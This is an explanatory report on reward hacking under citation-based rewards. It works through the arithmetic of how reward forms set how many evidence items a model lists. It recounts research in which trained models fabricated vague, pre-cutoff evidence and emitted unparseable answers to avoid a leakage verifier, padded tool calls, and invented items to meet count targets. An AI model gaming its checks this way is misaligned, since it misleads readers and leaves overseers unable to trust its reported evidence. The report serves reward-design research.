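# How language models shrink or invent evidence when a reward counts their citations

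## What a citation-based reward is and how a model is trained on it

A citation-based reward scores a language model during training on the evidence it gives with its answers. The score may depend on how many items the model lists, what form they take, or whether they pass a check. Developers use these rewards because they want answers that readers can verify. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, and a model can sometimes raise it by listing less evidence, repeating itself, staying vague or making things up.

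### One answer and several ways to score it

In the summer of 2021 the basketball player Patty Mills was between contracts. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had a language model predict the annual pay in his next contract, using only information that was public by 2 August 2021. The model, which they had trained for such forecasts, listed ten dated and numbered facts, wrote a paragraph of reasoning that cited all ten by number, in order, and predicted $6 million. According to the list, Mills played for the San Antonio Spurs (item [1]), averaged 8.3 points a game that season (item [2], dated 31 May 2021), and had won two championships, in 2014 and 2016 (item [9]). Item [5] gave the league's salary cap. Eight days after the cutoff Mills signed for an average of $6,037,250 a year.

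The forecast was excellent, but the evidence was worse than it looks. Zhang and Stadie themselves report that Mills averaged 10.8 points that season, and the Spurs did not win a championship in 2016.

Each numbered fact in the list is an evidence item, meaning a separately listed fact, finding or source that an answer offers as support. Coverage is the share of listed items that the reasoning cites, here ten out of ten. Zhang and Stadie instructed the model to cite every item at least once, so full coverage means that the model followed the format, whether or not the items are true.

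A verifier is the program or model that checks evidence items and feeds the result into the reward. Here it was a second language model, which judged only whether the date on each item was plausible for that kind of fact. A simple comparison with the cutoff then determined whether the item relied on hindsight. This check flagged one of the ten items, the statement that Mills was 33, because his birthday fell on 11 August. The age was correct, but the check still rejected it, and it passed an incorrect scoring average because that item had an early date. The check was working as intended, since Zhang and Stadie built it to catch hindsight rather than factual errors.

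The remaining measures apply to systems that work from supplied documents, which this model did not have. Source coverage is the share of the supplied sources that the answer cites. If a developer supplies five documents and the answer cites two, source coverage is 40 percent, regardless of the coverage of the answer's own list. Citation precision is the share of citations that pass a stated check, typically that the source supports the sentence next to the citation. Citation recall is the share of claims needing support that the cited sources support. If an answer makes four such claims and cites sources for only two, and those sources support them, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 50 percent.

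### From human raters to automatic scores

Deciding whether a given passage supports a given sentence is much easier than establishing whether an arbitrary claim is true, which is slow and often leaves careful people in disagreement. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built *WebGPT* around this difference. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to operate a text-only web browser. The model could copy an extract from the current page and store it as a reference, and it could write an answer only if it had stored at least one. Human raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, along with their references. A reward model learned to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and that prediction became the score to maximise.

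This score did not count citations, which affected it only by swaying a rater. Nakano and colleagues recognized that the procedure gives the model a reason to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They reported early signs of this in the way WebGPT accepted the assumptions built into questions. They also worried that citations make an answer look more authoritative than it is.

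The next year, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system that required stricter evidence. It had to back each answer with a verbatim quote from a page that Google Search had returned, and the software that generated the text could rule out invented quotes by blocking any that did not appear on the page. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it, and a reward model learned from these judgements. The raters found 80 percent of answers both plausible and supported on a set of fact-seeking questions, and 67 percent on a set that asked for explanations. But on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GopherCite sometimes supported a false claim with a real quote.

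Both systems needed people to read the evidence. The ALCE benchmark, introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), instead uses a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. For recall, the classifier judges whether all the sources a sentence cites, taken together, support it. For precision, according to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), the program removes one cited source and counts that citation as unnecessary if the remaining sources still support the sentence.

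These automatic verdicts agreed with human labels 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. The weak spot was idle citations. When the program flagged a citation as irrelevant, the human labels bore it out only 66.1 percent of the time, because the classifier could not register partial support. A benchmark can live with that. In a reward the same error would mean that about a third of the penalised citations are ones a human reader would have kept, which is a reason for a model to cite less. (Later verifiers may well do better; the figure belongs to the classifier of 2023.)

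Once programs could score citations, developers could train models on the scores. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) is an early example. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence, collected up to February 2025, and found reinforcement learning less common than supervised fine-tuning on good examples. Since then, developers of search agents, which are models that run their own searches before answering, have included citation scores in the reward. Shao, Asai and colleagues did this in *DR Tulu* (2026) for an agent that writes long research reports, and Zhang and Stadie cite CaRR, a 2026 method for training search agents with rewards that take account of citations.

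### The GRPO update

TEMPO and DR Tulu both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A completion is one answer sampled from the policy. One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. Sample a group of completions for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, Zhang and Stadie 12.
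2. Score each completion, which gives rewards r₁, r₂, and so on.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the completion's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that completions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose the reward is coverage, and four completions score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of the completion that cited its whole list, lowers it for the one that cited 60 percent, and pushes the other two in neither direction.

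If the scores had been 0.80, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.78, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. So if a group's completions tie on everything else, a tiny citation term determines the whole update. If they also tie on citations, the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics with a variant of GRPO, leaves out groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

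In the basic version, with one reward per completion, every token (a word or a piece of one) in a completion receives the same advantage, whether or not its sentence earned the reward. If the Mills answer had come up in training and scored above its group's mean, the false scoring average would have received the same upward push as the correct team name. The update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that a single round cannot move the policy very far, though many small rounds can. GRPO cannot reinforce an honest eight-item answer, or a dishonest one, unless the policy produces it in the sample.

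Most versions add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A coefficient, 0.04 in that paper, sets the penalty's weight. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

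A KL penalty discourages changes from the reference model's behavior, including its tendency to list eight items rather than three. But it doesn't protect against invented evidence if the reference model already invents it. When Zhang and Stadie asked a model without their training the Mills question, its evidence list included a four-year, $52 million contract for another player, Lonnie Walker IV, that never existed.

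### Reward hacking and four outcomes to keep apart

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes reward hacking as optimising a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true objective, in a way that leads to poor performance on the true objective. Its formal definition applies to a pair of rewards, where J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns under the first reward and J₂(π) is its average under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), meaning that moving from π to π′ raises the first score and lowers the second.

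Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot's and owner's rewards are unhackable, meaning that no change of plan raises the robot's reward while lowering the owner's. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. So leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

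Coverage easily fails the test when the aim is accurate evidence. A third system, which searched the web and filtered its own claims, also answered the Mills question. It gave the correct average of 10.8 points and cited 12 of its 13 items, for a coverage of 92.3 percent. The answer with the wrong average had 100 percent coverage. A policy that habitually wrote answers like that would score higher on coverage but serve the reader worse.

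Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that choose with some randomness, a proxy such as a citation score never conflicts with the true reward only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For finite sets of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, given a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds in correcting the theorem. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so it is closer to the first case. But a proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward, and whether a given training run finds such a change is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

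A looser definition of reward hacking is more useful for judging actual runs. Here it means scoring well on the measured reward while doing worse at what the reward's designers wanted it to measure. By the standard in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), "worse" means that the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator compresses many different behaviours into one number, which is a reason to expect reward hacking. The date check did this when it gave true and false items the same pass.

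Under a citation-based reward, evidence can deteriorate in four ways that call for different remedies:

- Fewer items. The list shrinks, say from eight items to three, though the three may be perfectly sound.
- Repeated items. The untrained model's answer about Mills had seven entries but only six distinct ones, because a sentence about D'Angelo Russell's contract appeared twice.
- Vague items. Item [10] in the trained model's answer described Mills as a key backup guard, which is hard to fault and almost useless for setting a salary.
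- Invented items, or fabricated evidence: a false fact stated as found, like the Walker contract, or a reference to a source that does not exist. A citation to a real document that the model never retrieved while answering is a separate fault, an unretrieved citation.

Counting the items shows whether the evidence has shrunk, but not whether any of it is invented. Removing duplicates exposes repetition but leaves vague filler in place. The repeated Russell entry and the Walker contract came from a model that had not been trained with a citation-based reward, so finding such faults after training does not by itself show that the reward caused them. Showing that requires a comparison with the model before training.

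Zhang and Stadie call the drift towards a fixed, minimal number of evidence items "template collapse". Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use the same term for reasoning text that varies in wording but hardly depends on the question. The two can occur separately. For example, a policy might list exactly three items every time but still select them based on the question. In this report, "template collapse" refers only to the drift in the number of items, and "input-agnostic reasoning" refers to the phenomenon in *RAGEN-2*.

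## How the counting rule sets the number of items

The number of evidence items a trained policy lists depends heavily on how its reward combines separate items into one number. As an idealised example, suppose a question has eight possible items, which the verifier would pass with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy has access to these probabilities, can list any number of the items, and trains until its expected reward is as high as possible. A safer item never earns less than a riskier one, so a list of m items will consist of the m safest.

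Let m be the number of items listed and S the number of those that pass. The expected value of S is the sum of the listed items' probabilities of passing, which is 0.95 for one item, 1.85 for two, 2.65 for three, 3.25 for four, 3.75 for five, 4.15 for six, 4.45 for seven, and 4.65 for all eight. Most citation-based rewards combine S and m, and the best m ranges from zero to unlimited depending on how they do so.

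### Rewards with no charge for extra items

The simplest rule gives a point for each item and checks nothing. Each additional item then earns as much as the first, so only the completion's length limit caps the number. If the rule instead gives a point only for each item that passes a check, with no penalty for failures, the weakest of the eight still adds 0.2 to the expected reward. The model therefore includes all eight, along with any other item that has some chance of passing.

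A model can learn to pad its output when a reward counts the useful items and does not penalize extra ones. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to call chemistry software, and one version of its reward counted how many of the needed calls the model made but did not penalize other calls. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. The model made 18.33, half of them repeats, and in 97 percent of episodes it reached its call limit without answering. The average fell to about 3.1 under versions of the reward that also scored the share of calls that were needed. The experiment involved tool calls rather than evidence items, but a reward that counts citations without penalizing extra ones has the same structure.

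Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found something similar in written answers. Their starting reward was the weighted share of desired points that an answer covered, a form of recall. A model trained with this reward on medical questions wrote longer answers with more errors and more needless content, and a judge model preferred them to the untrained model's answers only 10.6 percent of the time. Their replacement reward, FORK, combines recall with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Training with FORK raised the win rate to 68.0 percent, with similar recall and much shorter answers.

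FORK combines the two quantities in an F-score, a weighted harmonic mean. In the eight-item example, if a complete answer needs five supported facts, the equally weighted version (F1) is 2S/(m + 5), and an extra item raises it only if its pass probability exceeds half the current score. F1 is highest with six items, at just over 0.75. Calculating it requires knowing how many facts a complete answer needs. Ryu and colleagues had a list of desired points for every question, but for most open questions nobody knows that number. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites this difficulty to explain why automatic fact-checkers concentrate on precision.

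The easiest way to pad a list is to repeat an item. If every copy counts, listing the safest item eight times gives an expected S of 7.6, compared with 4.65 for eight different items. FORK deals with this by making sentences that address the same desired point share a single point of credit. Counting distinct wordings is a weaker defence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested a reward for mathematics solutions containing four-word sequences that no other sampled solution had. The policy often raised its score by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

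### Averages, coverage and pure penalties

Dividing S by m reverses the incentive, so the best list has a single item. The average pass rate is 0.95 with one item and falls with each addition, reaching 0.58 with all eight. A new item raises the average only if its own pass probability is above the current average, which can't happen when items are added in order from safest to riskiest.

*Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering* (Robertson, 2002) describes the same rule for a system that decides which incoming documents to send to a user. Once the system has sent enough documents, the obvious rule is to send any further document whose chance of relevance exceeds the precision so far. Robertson points out that even this rule sends too many documents if the aim is the highest possible precision, because a few near-certain documents can raise precision more than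 many that are only slightly above average.

Chen and colleagues point out that a language model can write one correct fact much more easily than fifty without an error, and both answers have perfect precision. Their reward, S/(m + 1), divides the number of supported claims, S, by the total number of claims, m, plus one. They added the one to avoid dividing by zero, but it also changes the best length. In the example, the reward is 0.48 for one item, 0.62 for two, 0.66 for three and 0.65 for four, so three is the best number. They also tried a bonus of λ·log(1 + S), which grows with the number of supported claims, but by less for each additional one. With λ at 0.01 the best number in the example is still three, and with λ at 0.1 it is four.

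Coverage is also an average, with citations in place of passes, and it can rise while the number of cited items falls. Suppose one completion lists nine items and its reasoning cites five, for a coverage of 5/9, or 0.56. Another lists three and cites all three, for a coverage of 1. The second scores nearly twice as high with two fewer cited items. Coverage rewards deleting items the reasoning doesn't use, rather than short lists as such, since a policy could also reach 1 by citing all nine. But deleting four items is presumably easier than finding a use for them. Once the reasoning cites everything on the list, coverage is the same for nine items as for one, so it does nothing to counter any other pressure towards brevity.

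A reward that only penalizes bad items favors an empty list. Zhang and Stadie use exp(−0.5n) to penalize items that rely on hindsight, where n is the number of such items. If n instead counts failed items in the example, and items fail independently, the expected reward is 0.98 for one item, 0.73 for four and 0.22 for all eight. An empty list scores 1. Even the item that passes 95 percent of the time is not worth listing, because it can lower the reward but never raise it.

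### A price on each failure

If the reward adds 1 for each item that passes and subtracts L for each that fails, the best number of items depends on their pass probabilities. An item with pass probability p has an expected value of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), the inclusion threshold. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the policy lists the four items above it. The fifth item, at exactly 0.5, has an expected value of zero. With L = 2, the threshold rises to 2/3 and the policy lists three items. With L = 0.5, it falls to 1/3 and the policy lists six.

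This rule scores each item separately, so the best number of items is the number of solid facts available for the question, whether that is two or twelve. Under a plain average, a longer list can never score higher than its best item would alone.

Information retrieval has used such scores for decades. In TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, the *Filtering Track* gave two points for each relevant document a system sent and took one away for each irrelevant document. Under this rule, a system maximizes its expected score by sending every document whose probability of relevance is above 0.33. The track also put a lower bound on the score. In a training reward, such a bound would let a model add more items without penalty once its list had reached the minimum score.

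*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for tests of factual knowledge, starting from the threshold. The test states a confidence level t in its instructions and charges t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then beats "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.9 makes the charge 9. (The paper pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a charge of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

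*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the rule as a training reward, giving 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The paper cautions that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its own chance of success. Evidence poses the same problem, since a policy that mistakes items with a 0.3 chance of being correct for items with a 0.7 chance will list them under L = 1 and has to learn from the losses.

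### Count targets and denominator floors are the same device

Developers who want to reward the average item score, S/m, without encouraging shorter lists can use either of two equivalent methods. Here S is the sum of the item scores and m is the number of items. The first method multiplies the average by a quality gate, a factor usually between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward when evidence is poor. In this case the gate is min(m/T, 1), where T is the number of items below which the gate lowers the reward. The second method sets a minimum of T for the denominator, which makes the reward S/max(m, T).

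The two are identical for any list that is not empty:

- If m is at least T, the gate equals 1 and max(m, T) equals m. Both rewards are S/m.
- If m is below T, the gate is m/T, and (S/m) × (m/T) = S/T. The floor also makes the denominator T, so both rewards are S/T.

For an empty list S/m is undefined and the developer has to choose a score by hand, while the floor version gives 0.

*GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026), a model that answers questions about hospital records, uses a floor of four. Zhang and Stadie use a count target of eight. Long before either, TREC used a floor in a measure that divided the number of relevant documents a system sent by the total it sent or a fixed minimum, whichever was larger. The identity also applies to coverage if S counts cited items. With a target of eight, coverage for the completion that cites three of three items falls from 1 to 3/8, while the completion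 that cites five of nine stays at 5/9 and now scores higher.

With T = 4, the expected rewards in the eight-item example are 0.24, 0.46, 0.66 and 0.81 for one to four items, and 0.75, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.58 for five to eight. The expected reward is highest at four items, and it is 0.15 lower at three but only 0.06 lower at five. Robertson, working with TREC's version of this measure, had to guess in advance how many documents a given setting would send. Because falling short lowers the score more than overshooting does, Robertson aimed 25 percent above the target.

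The best number of items is four because the target, T, is four, and the quality of the items hardly matters. Below the target the denominator is fixed, so any item with some chance of passing raises the expected score. Above the target the score is the average over all the items listed. If they are sorted from most to least likely to pass, adding the next one can't raise that average. Apart from ties, the best length is therefore exactly T whenever a question offers at least T items with some chance of passing. If T is 8, the policy scores best by listing all eight, including the one that fails four times in five. If T is 4 and only two items are worth mentioning, adding two bad ones still raises the expected score, as long as they have some chance of passing. So a device meant to prevent template collapse can replace a small fixed number of items with a larger one, which may well be an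 improvement but doesn't adapt the list to the question.

The following table compares the reward forms on the same eight items.

| Reward | When one more item raises it | Best number of items (expected reward) |
|---|---|---|
| One point per item, unchecked | Always | No limit |
| One point per pass | Any chance of passing | All eight (4.65) |
| F1, with five facts needed | Chance above half the current score | Six (0.75) |
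| One point per pass, minus 0.5 per failure | Chance above 1/3 | Six (3.2) |
| One point per pass, minus 1 per failure | Chance above 1/2 | Four (2.5) |
| Average with a count target of four | Any chance up to four items, then a chance above the average | Four (0.81) |
| Passes divided by items plus one | Chance above the current score | Three (0.66) |
| Average pass rate | Chance above the average | One (0.95) |
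| exp(−0.5 × failures) | Never | None (1) |

### What a weak check changes

These calculations use an item's chance of passing the check, not its chance of being true. Suppose a verifier passes true items with probability a and invented ones with probability b. If each pass adds one point and each failure subtracts L points, reporting a true item raises the expected reward when a is above L/(1 + L), and inventing one raises it when b is. The developer therefore needs an L that puts this threshold between b and a. For a check that passes 90 percent of true items and 30 percent of invented ones, any L between 0.43 and 9 works. But if the check looks only at form, such as a plausible date or a well-formed reference, b is about as large as a, and no choice of L can encourage true items without also encouraging invented ones.

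A count target gives the policy more reason to invent items, because below the target an invented item raises the expected reward if it has any chance of passing. If T = 8 and the policy has only three real items, filling each of the five empty places with an invented item adds b/8 to the expected reward, or about 0.04 when b is 0.3. The policy can earn that reward honestly only by finding more real evidence, which doesn't exist for some questions.

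Vague wording makes an item more likely to pass without making it false, as in the description of Patty Mills as a key backup guard. Suppose the policy can reword each of the eight items so loosely that it passes 95 percent of the time. With a count target of four, the best expected reward rises from 0.81 to 0.95. With a penalty of 1 per failure, it rises from 2.5 for four precise items to 7.2 for eight vague ones, so the penalty no longer keeps the list short.

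An item can also be precise and true but irrelevant. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then gave many correct facts about it, all of which would pass a check on truth alone.

### How GRPO enlarges small differences

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so expected rewards indicate which way training pushes but are a poor guide to how hard. Suppose four completions have rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, where the last includes a small bonus for evidence. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three and 1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for three wrong answers and one right one, give exactly the same advantages. If one completion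 in a group of N has a higher reward than the rest, which tie, its advantage is √(N − 1) however small the gap. That is about 3.3 in a group of 12 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

(These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample version, which divides by one less than the group size and would give −0.5 and 1.5.)

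Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation can especially distort evidence scores, because these are usually fractions. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that in a group of eight rewards that are each 0 or 1, and not all equal, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it has a similar effect in every group. If each reward is instead an average over n people's judgements, the division can enlarge a single person's vote up to n times. They trained models to recommend films and other items that people on Reddit had suggested. When one list in a group matches a title that only one person out of 40 named, it can get the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One of their runs with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another model, with a control on list length, trained normally on averaged rewards,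 and they describe the enlargement as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

The division also magnifies noise in the verifier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* treats a reward as true quality plus noise and shows that this happens when completions are nearly equal in quality. Removing the division raised a model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7 to 52.6 percent when the reward came from a noisy learned model. It made little difference on mathematics, where the rewards were exact 0/1 values. A language model checking eight evidence items is surely closer to the noisy case.

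Developers can leave the division out, as Chen and colleagues did when they followed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division separates GRPO's objective from Dr. GRPO's. Without it, the completion with the 0.02 bonus gets an advantage of 0.015, and the lone right answer gets 0.75. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library used in such training, describes a setting that turns the division off and warns that the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards. It also describes a compromise that takes the mean from the group and the standard deviation from the whole batch.

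### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

The idealised policy can identify its weak items, but a real policy has to learn to do this. Until it does, shortening the list gains nothing on average, because dropping items at random leaves the expected pass rate at 0.58 for every length. The better length is also hard to detect when two lengths score nearly the same. Under S/(m + 1), three items score about 0.01 higher than four, while the score of a four-item list varies by about 0.15 from one question to the next, depending on which items pass. Detecting the difference would take hundreds of comparisons.

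GRPO also has to sample a short list before it can reinforce one, but a policy whose lists vary between seven and nine items can get there in small steps. None of the checked rewards in the table falls as the number of items moves toward the number that scores best. If the reward is an average, for example, removing the weakest item raises it each time, from eight items down to one. Reaching an empty list may be harder if every list in the model's earlier training had at least one item.

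A KL penalty protects the original length of the list less well when changing that length gains more reward. In the simplest textbook setting, with a penalty coefficient β on the whole completion and no rescaling of rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each completion by exp(reward/β) and then renormalises. With β at 0.04, the gap of 0.37 between the average reward for one item and the average for eight multiplies the odds of listing one item rather than eight by about 10,000. Even if the reference model listed eight items 10,000 times as often as one, the trained policy would do both about equally often. A gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the penalty would mostly preserve the original length. GRPO changes this balance because it adds the penalty directly to the loss, as *Part I* (2025) sets out. Dividing by a small standard deviation therefore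 enlarges the reward term but not the penalty.

Most rewards score the answer as well as the evidence, and a fuller list may help the model get the answer right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the average pass rate has a weight of 0.2. Cutting the list from eight items to one raises the average pass rate by 0.37, which adds 0.2 × 0.37, or about 0.074, to the reward. The cut therefore increases the total reward only if accuracy falls by less than 7.4 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't fall at all if the model would give the same answer whatever it listed.

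The assumption that the eight items stay the same fails most clearly. Chen and colleagues trained one model on S/(m + 1) alone, which favours three items in the worked example. Precision rose from 45.0 to 69.7 percent, as expected. But the number of supported facts per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 30.0, and the total number of facts fell only from about 46 to 40. The model could evidently produce new facts that would count as supported, so it could raise its average without cutting its answers to a few facts. Those new facts were not always useful. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5 percent of the time. When Chen and colleagues added the small bonus for more supported facts, precision and the number of facts both rose again, but the preference rate fell to 36.9 percent. In these answers, they found more general statements that were correct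 but less relevant to the question.

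## Four versions of one reward in a forecasting model

Real training is messier than the idealised case, in which the policy had access to every item's chance of passing and trained until it could gain nothing more. Zhang and Stadie rewrote the reward for their forecasting model three times, because the model's evidence became vague, its answers became unreadable or its lists shrank. They describe each of the four versions in a paragraph of an appendix, with a few before-and-after figures.

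### Forecasting events that have already happened

Testing a forecaster on future events is slow, so researchers often ask language models to "predict" past ones, using only what the public knew before a cutoff date. But a model may have read about the outcome during its original training. Zhang and Stadie call it leakage when a model uses information from after the cutoff, and their method, TEMPO, trains a model to avoid it. Even when a prompt forbade later information, their two models still leaked in 2 to 13 percent of evidence items.

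They set three tasks. The first was to rank five companies from the same sector by their stock returns over six months. The second was to predict an athlete's average annual pay in a new contract, with training on American football, baseball and ice hockey and testing on basketball. The third was to estimate the probability that the petitioner, the party asking a US court to act, wins the case. Each task had about 900 to 1,200 training questions. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (below, the 30B and 35B models).

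Each completion is a JSON object, a structured text format that a program can read, with the same parts as the Patty Mills answer. The date on each evidence item is supposed to be the day the fact became public. The verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, checks only these dates. If a date is too early, such as the last day of a quarter for results that come out one or two months later, the verifier replaces it with a realistic one. If the date then falls after the cutoff, the item counts as leaked.

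### Version 1: vague evidence and unreadable answers

The first reward combined leakage and accuracy into one score. The weight on leakage started at 0.95 and fell gradually to 0.80 during training. Zhang and Stadie logged coverage but left it out of the reward. An evidence item could therefore lower the score by leaking, but could raise it only by improving the forecast.

Within 50 training steps, coverage fell from 88 to 53 percent. According to Zhang and Stadie, the model learned to fabricate vague, safe-sounding evidence with dates before the cutoff, while keeping the number of citable items low. They report no examples from this run and no counts of items or fabrications. By step 200, the program could not parse over 90 percent of answers, up from 2 percent. Zhang and Stadie blame a penalty for malformed answers that was too weak to outweigh the pressure to reduce leakage. Presumably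 an unreadable answer helped because it contained nothing the verifier could flag.

These two failures may overlap. The published evaluation gives an unparseable answer a coverage of zero, and if the training logs did the same, unparseable answers alone would have lowered the average. At the start, when 2 percent of answers were unparseable, the rest would have averaged about 90 percent coverage. If they had stayed there, the overall average would have fallen to 53 percent once 41 percent of answers were unparseable. Zhang and Stadie don't give the failure rate at step 50, but if it rose steadily to 90 percent over 200 steps, it would have been about 24 percent by then. That would explain a fall in average coverage to about 68 percent, but not to 53. So the parseable answers probably did cite less of their evidence, though their coverage perhaps fell less than the overall average did.

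In the main text, Zhang and Stadie give a different reason for abandoning a single score. They argue that accuracy varies so much between completions that it would outweigh the leakage signal. In version 1, leakage seems to have outweighed accuracy instead. If accuracy had the remaining weight of 0.05, accuracy scores would have had to vary 19 times as much as leakage scores to have equal influence. The run Zhang and Stadie describe reduced leakage but made almost everything else worse.

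### Versions 2 and 3: a stable run with shorter lists

Version 2 rewarded leakage control and accuracy separately. If a group of completions contained any leaked item, it received the leakage reward, which included a small bonus for coverage. Otherwise, it received a reward for accuracy multiplied by a coverage gate. This stabilised coverage, but on another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, training on the salary task began to degenerate at step 35 and halted at step 63.

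Zhang and Stadie identify causes that have little to do with evidence. The penalty for malformed answers had no upper limit, so the push away from them was 11 to 99 times as strong as the push towards good answers. A long, mostly correct answer with a JSON error at the end received the same penalty as gibberish. They also blame their weighting of the two modes, which weakened the learning signal.

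For version 3 they removed those weights, reduced the penalty for long near-misses and capped the penalty in general. When a group has at least two readable completions, a malformed one receives the advantage max(min(a) − 1, −5 × max(a)), where a is the list of the readable completions' advantages. Zhang and Stadie write that this always places malformed answers below the worst readable one, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Suppose ten of eleven readable completions tie and the eleventh leaks. Their within-group advantages are about 0.32 each for the ten and −3.16 for the leaky one. A malformed completion then gets the larger of −4.16 and −1.58, so training pushes only half as hard against it as against the readable answer with the leak. (The reduction for near-misses has a similar slip. The formula leaves the longest malformed answers with 50 percent of the penalty, not the 30 percent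 that the accompanying description gives.)

Version 3 trained without breaking down, but a new problem appeared on the 35B model. Its evidence lists shrank from 7–9 items to 3–5, and its reasoning from more than 150 words to 60–80. Zhang and Stadie named this template collapse. They explain that the performance reward depended only on forecast accuracy, so nothing penalised the decline.

That explains why nothing stopped the lists from shrinking. They likely shrank because leakage mode penalizes leaked items, and every extra item is another chance to leak. Before training, 11.9 percent of the 35B model's evidence items on the salary test leaked. If items leak independently at that rate, the expected leakage reward, exp(−0.5n) for n leaked items, is 0.68 for a list of eight and 0.83 for a list of four. The coverage gate, if version 3 kept it, would not have prevented this, because citing four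 items out of four gets the same reward as citing eight out of eight.

Two further changes in version 3 may have helped the policy settle on a narrow format. Zhang and Stadie lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6, which makes the completions in a group more alike. They also raised the clipping limit, so a token's probability could grow by a factor of 2 in one round before clipping took effect, instead of 1.4. They didn't test either change separately.

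### Version 4 in full

The final reward keeps the two modes and adds explicit targets for the lengths of the list and the reasoning. For each question, the policy writes 12 completions. If none contains a leaked item, the group is in performance mode. Otherwise, all 12 are in leakage mode, including the clean ones.

If each completion has a 10 percent chance of containing a leak, all 12 in a group are clean only 28 percent of the time. At a 1 percent chance, all 12 are clean 89 percent of the time. Training therefore shifts towards accuracy automatically as leakage falls. In the 35B model's salary run, every group contained a leak at the start. The share of groups in performance mode passed 50 percent at step 25 of 211 and reached 81 percent by the end.

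In performance mode, the reward is the accuracy of the forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by three quality gates:

- The coverage gate is max(coverage, 0.20). The floor preserves a fifth of the reward even when the reasoning cites nothing, so that a completion can still earn something for accuracy.
- The count gate is min(distinct items/8, 1).
- The length gate is min(words of reasoning/120, 1).

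Zhang and Stadie based the targets on the untrained models, which typically listed 7 to 9 items and wrote 150 to 170 words of reasoning. They wanted the gates to penalise models for falling below that baseline without requiring them to exceed it.

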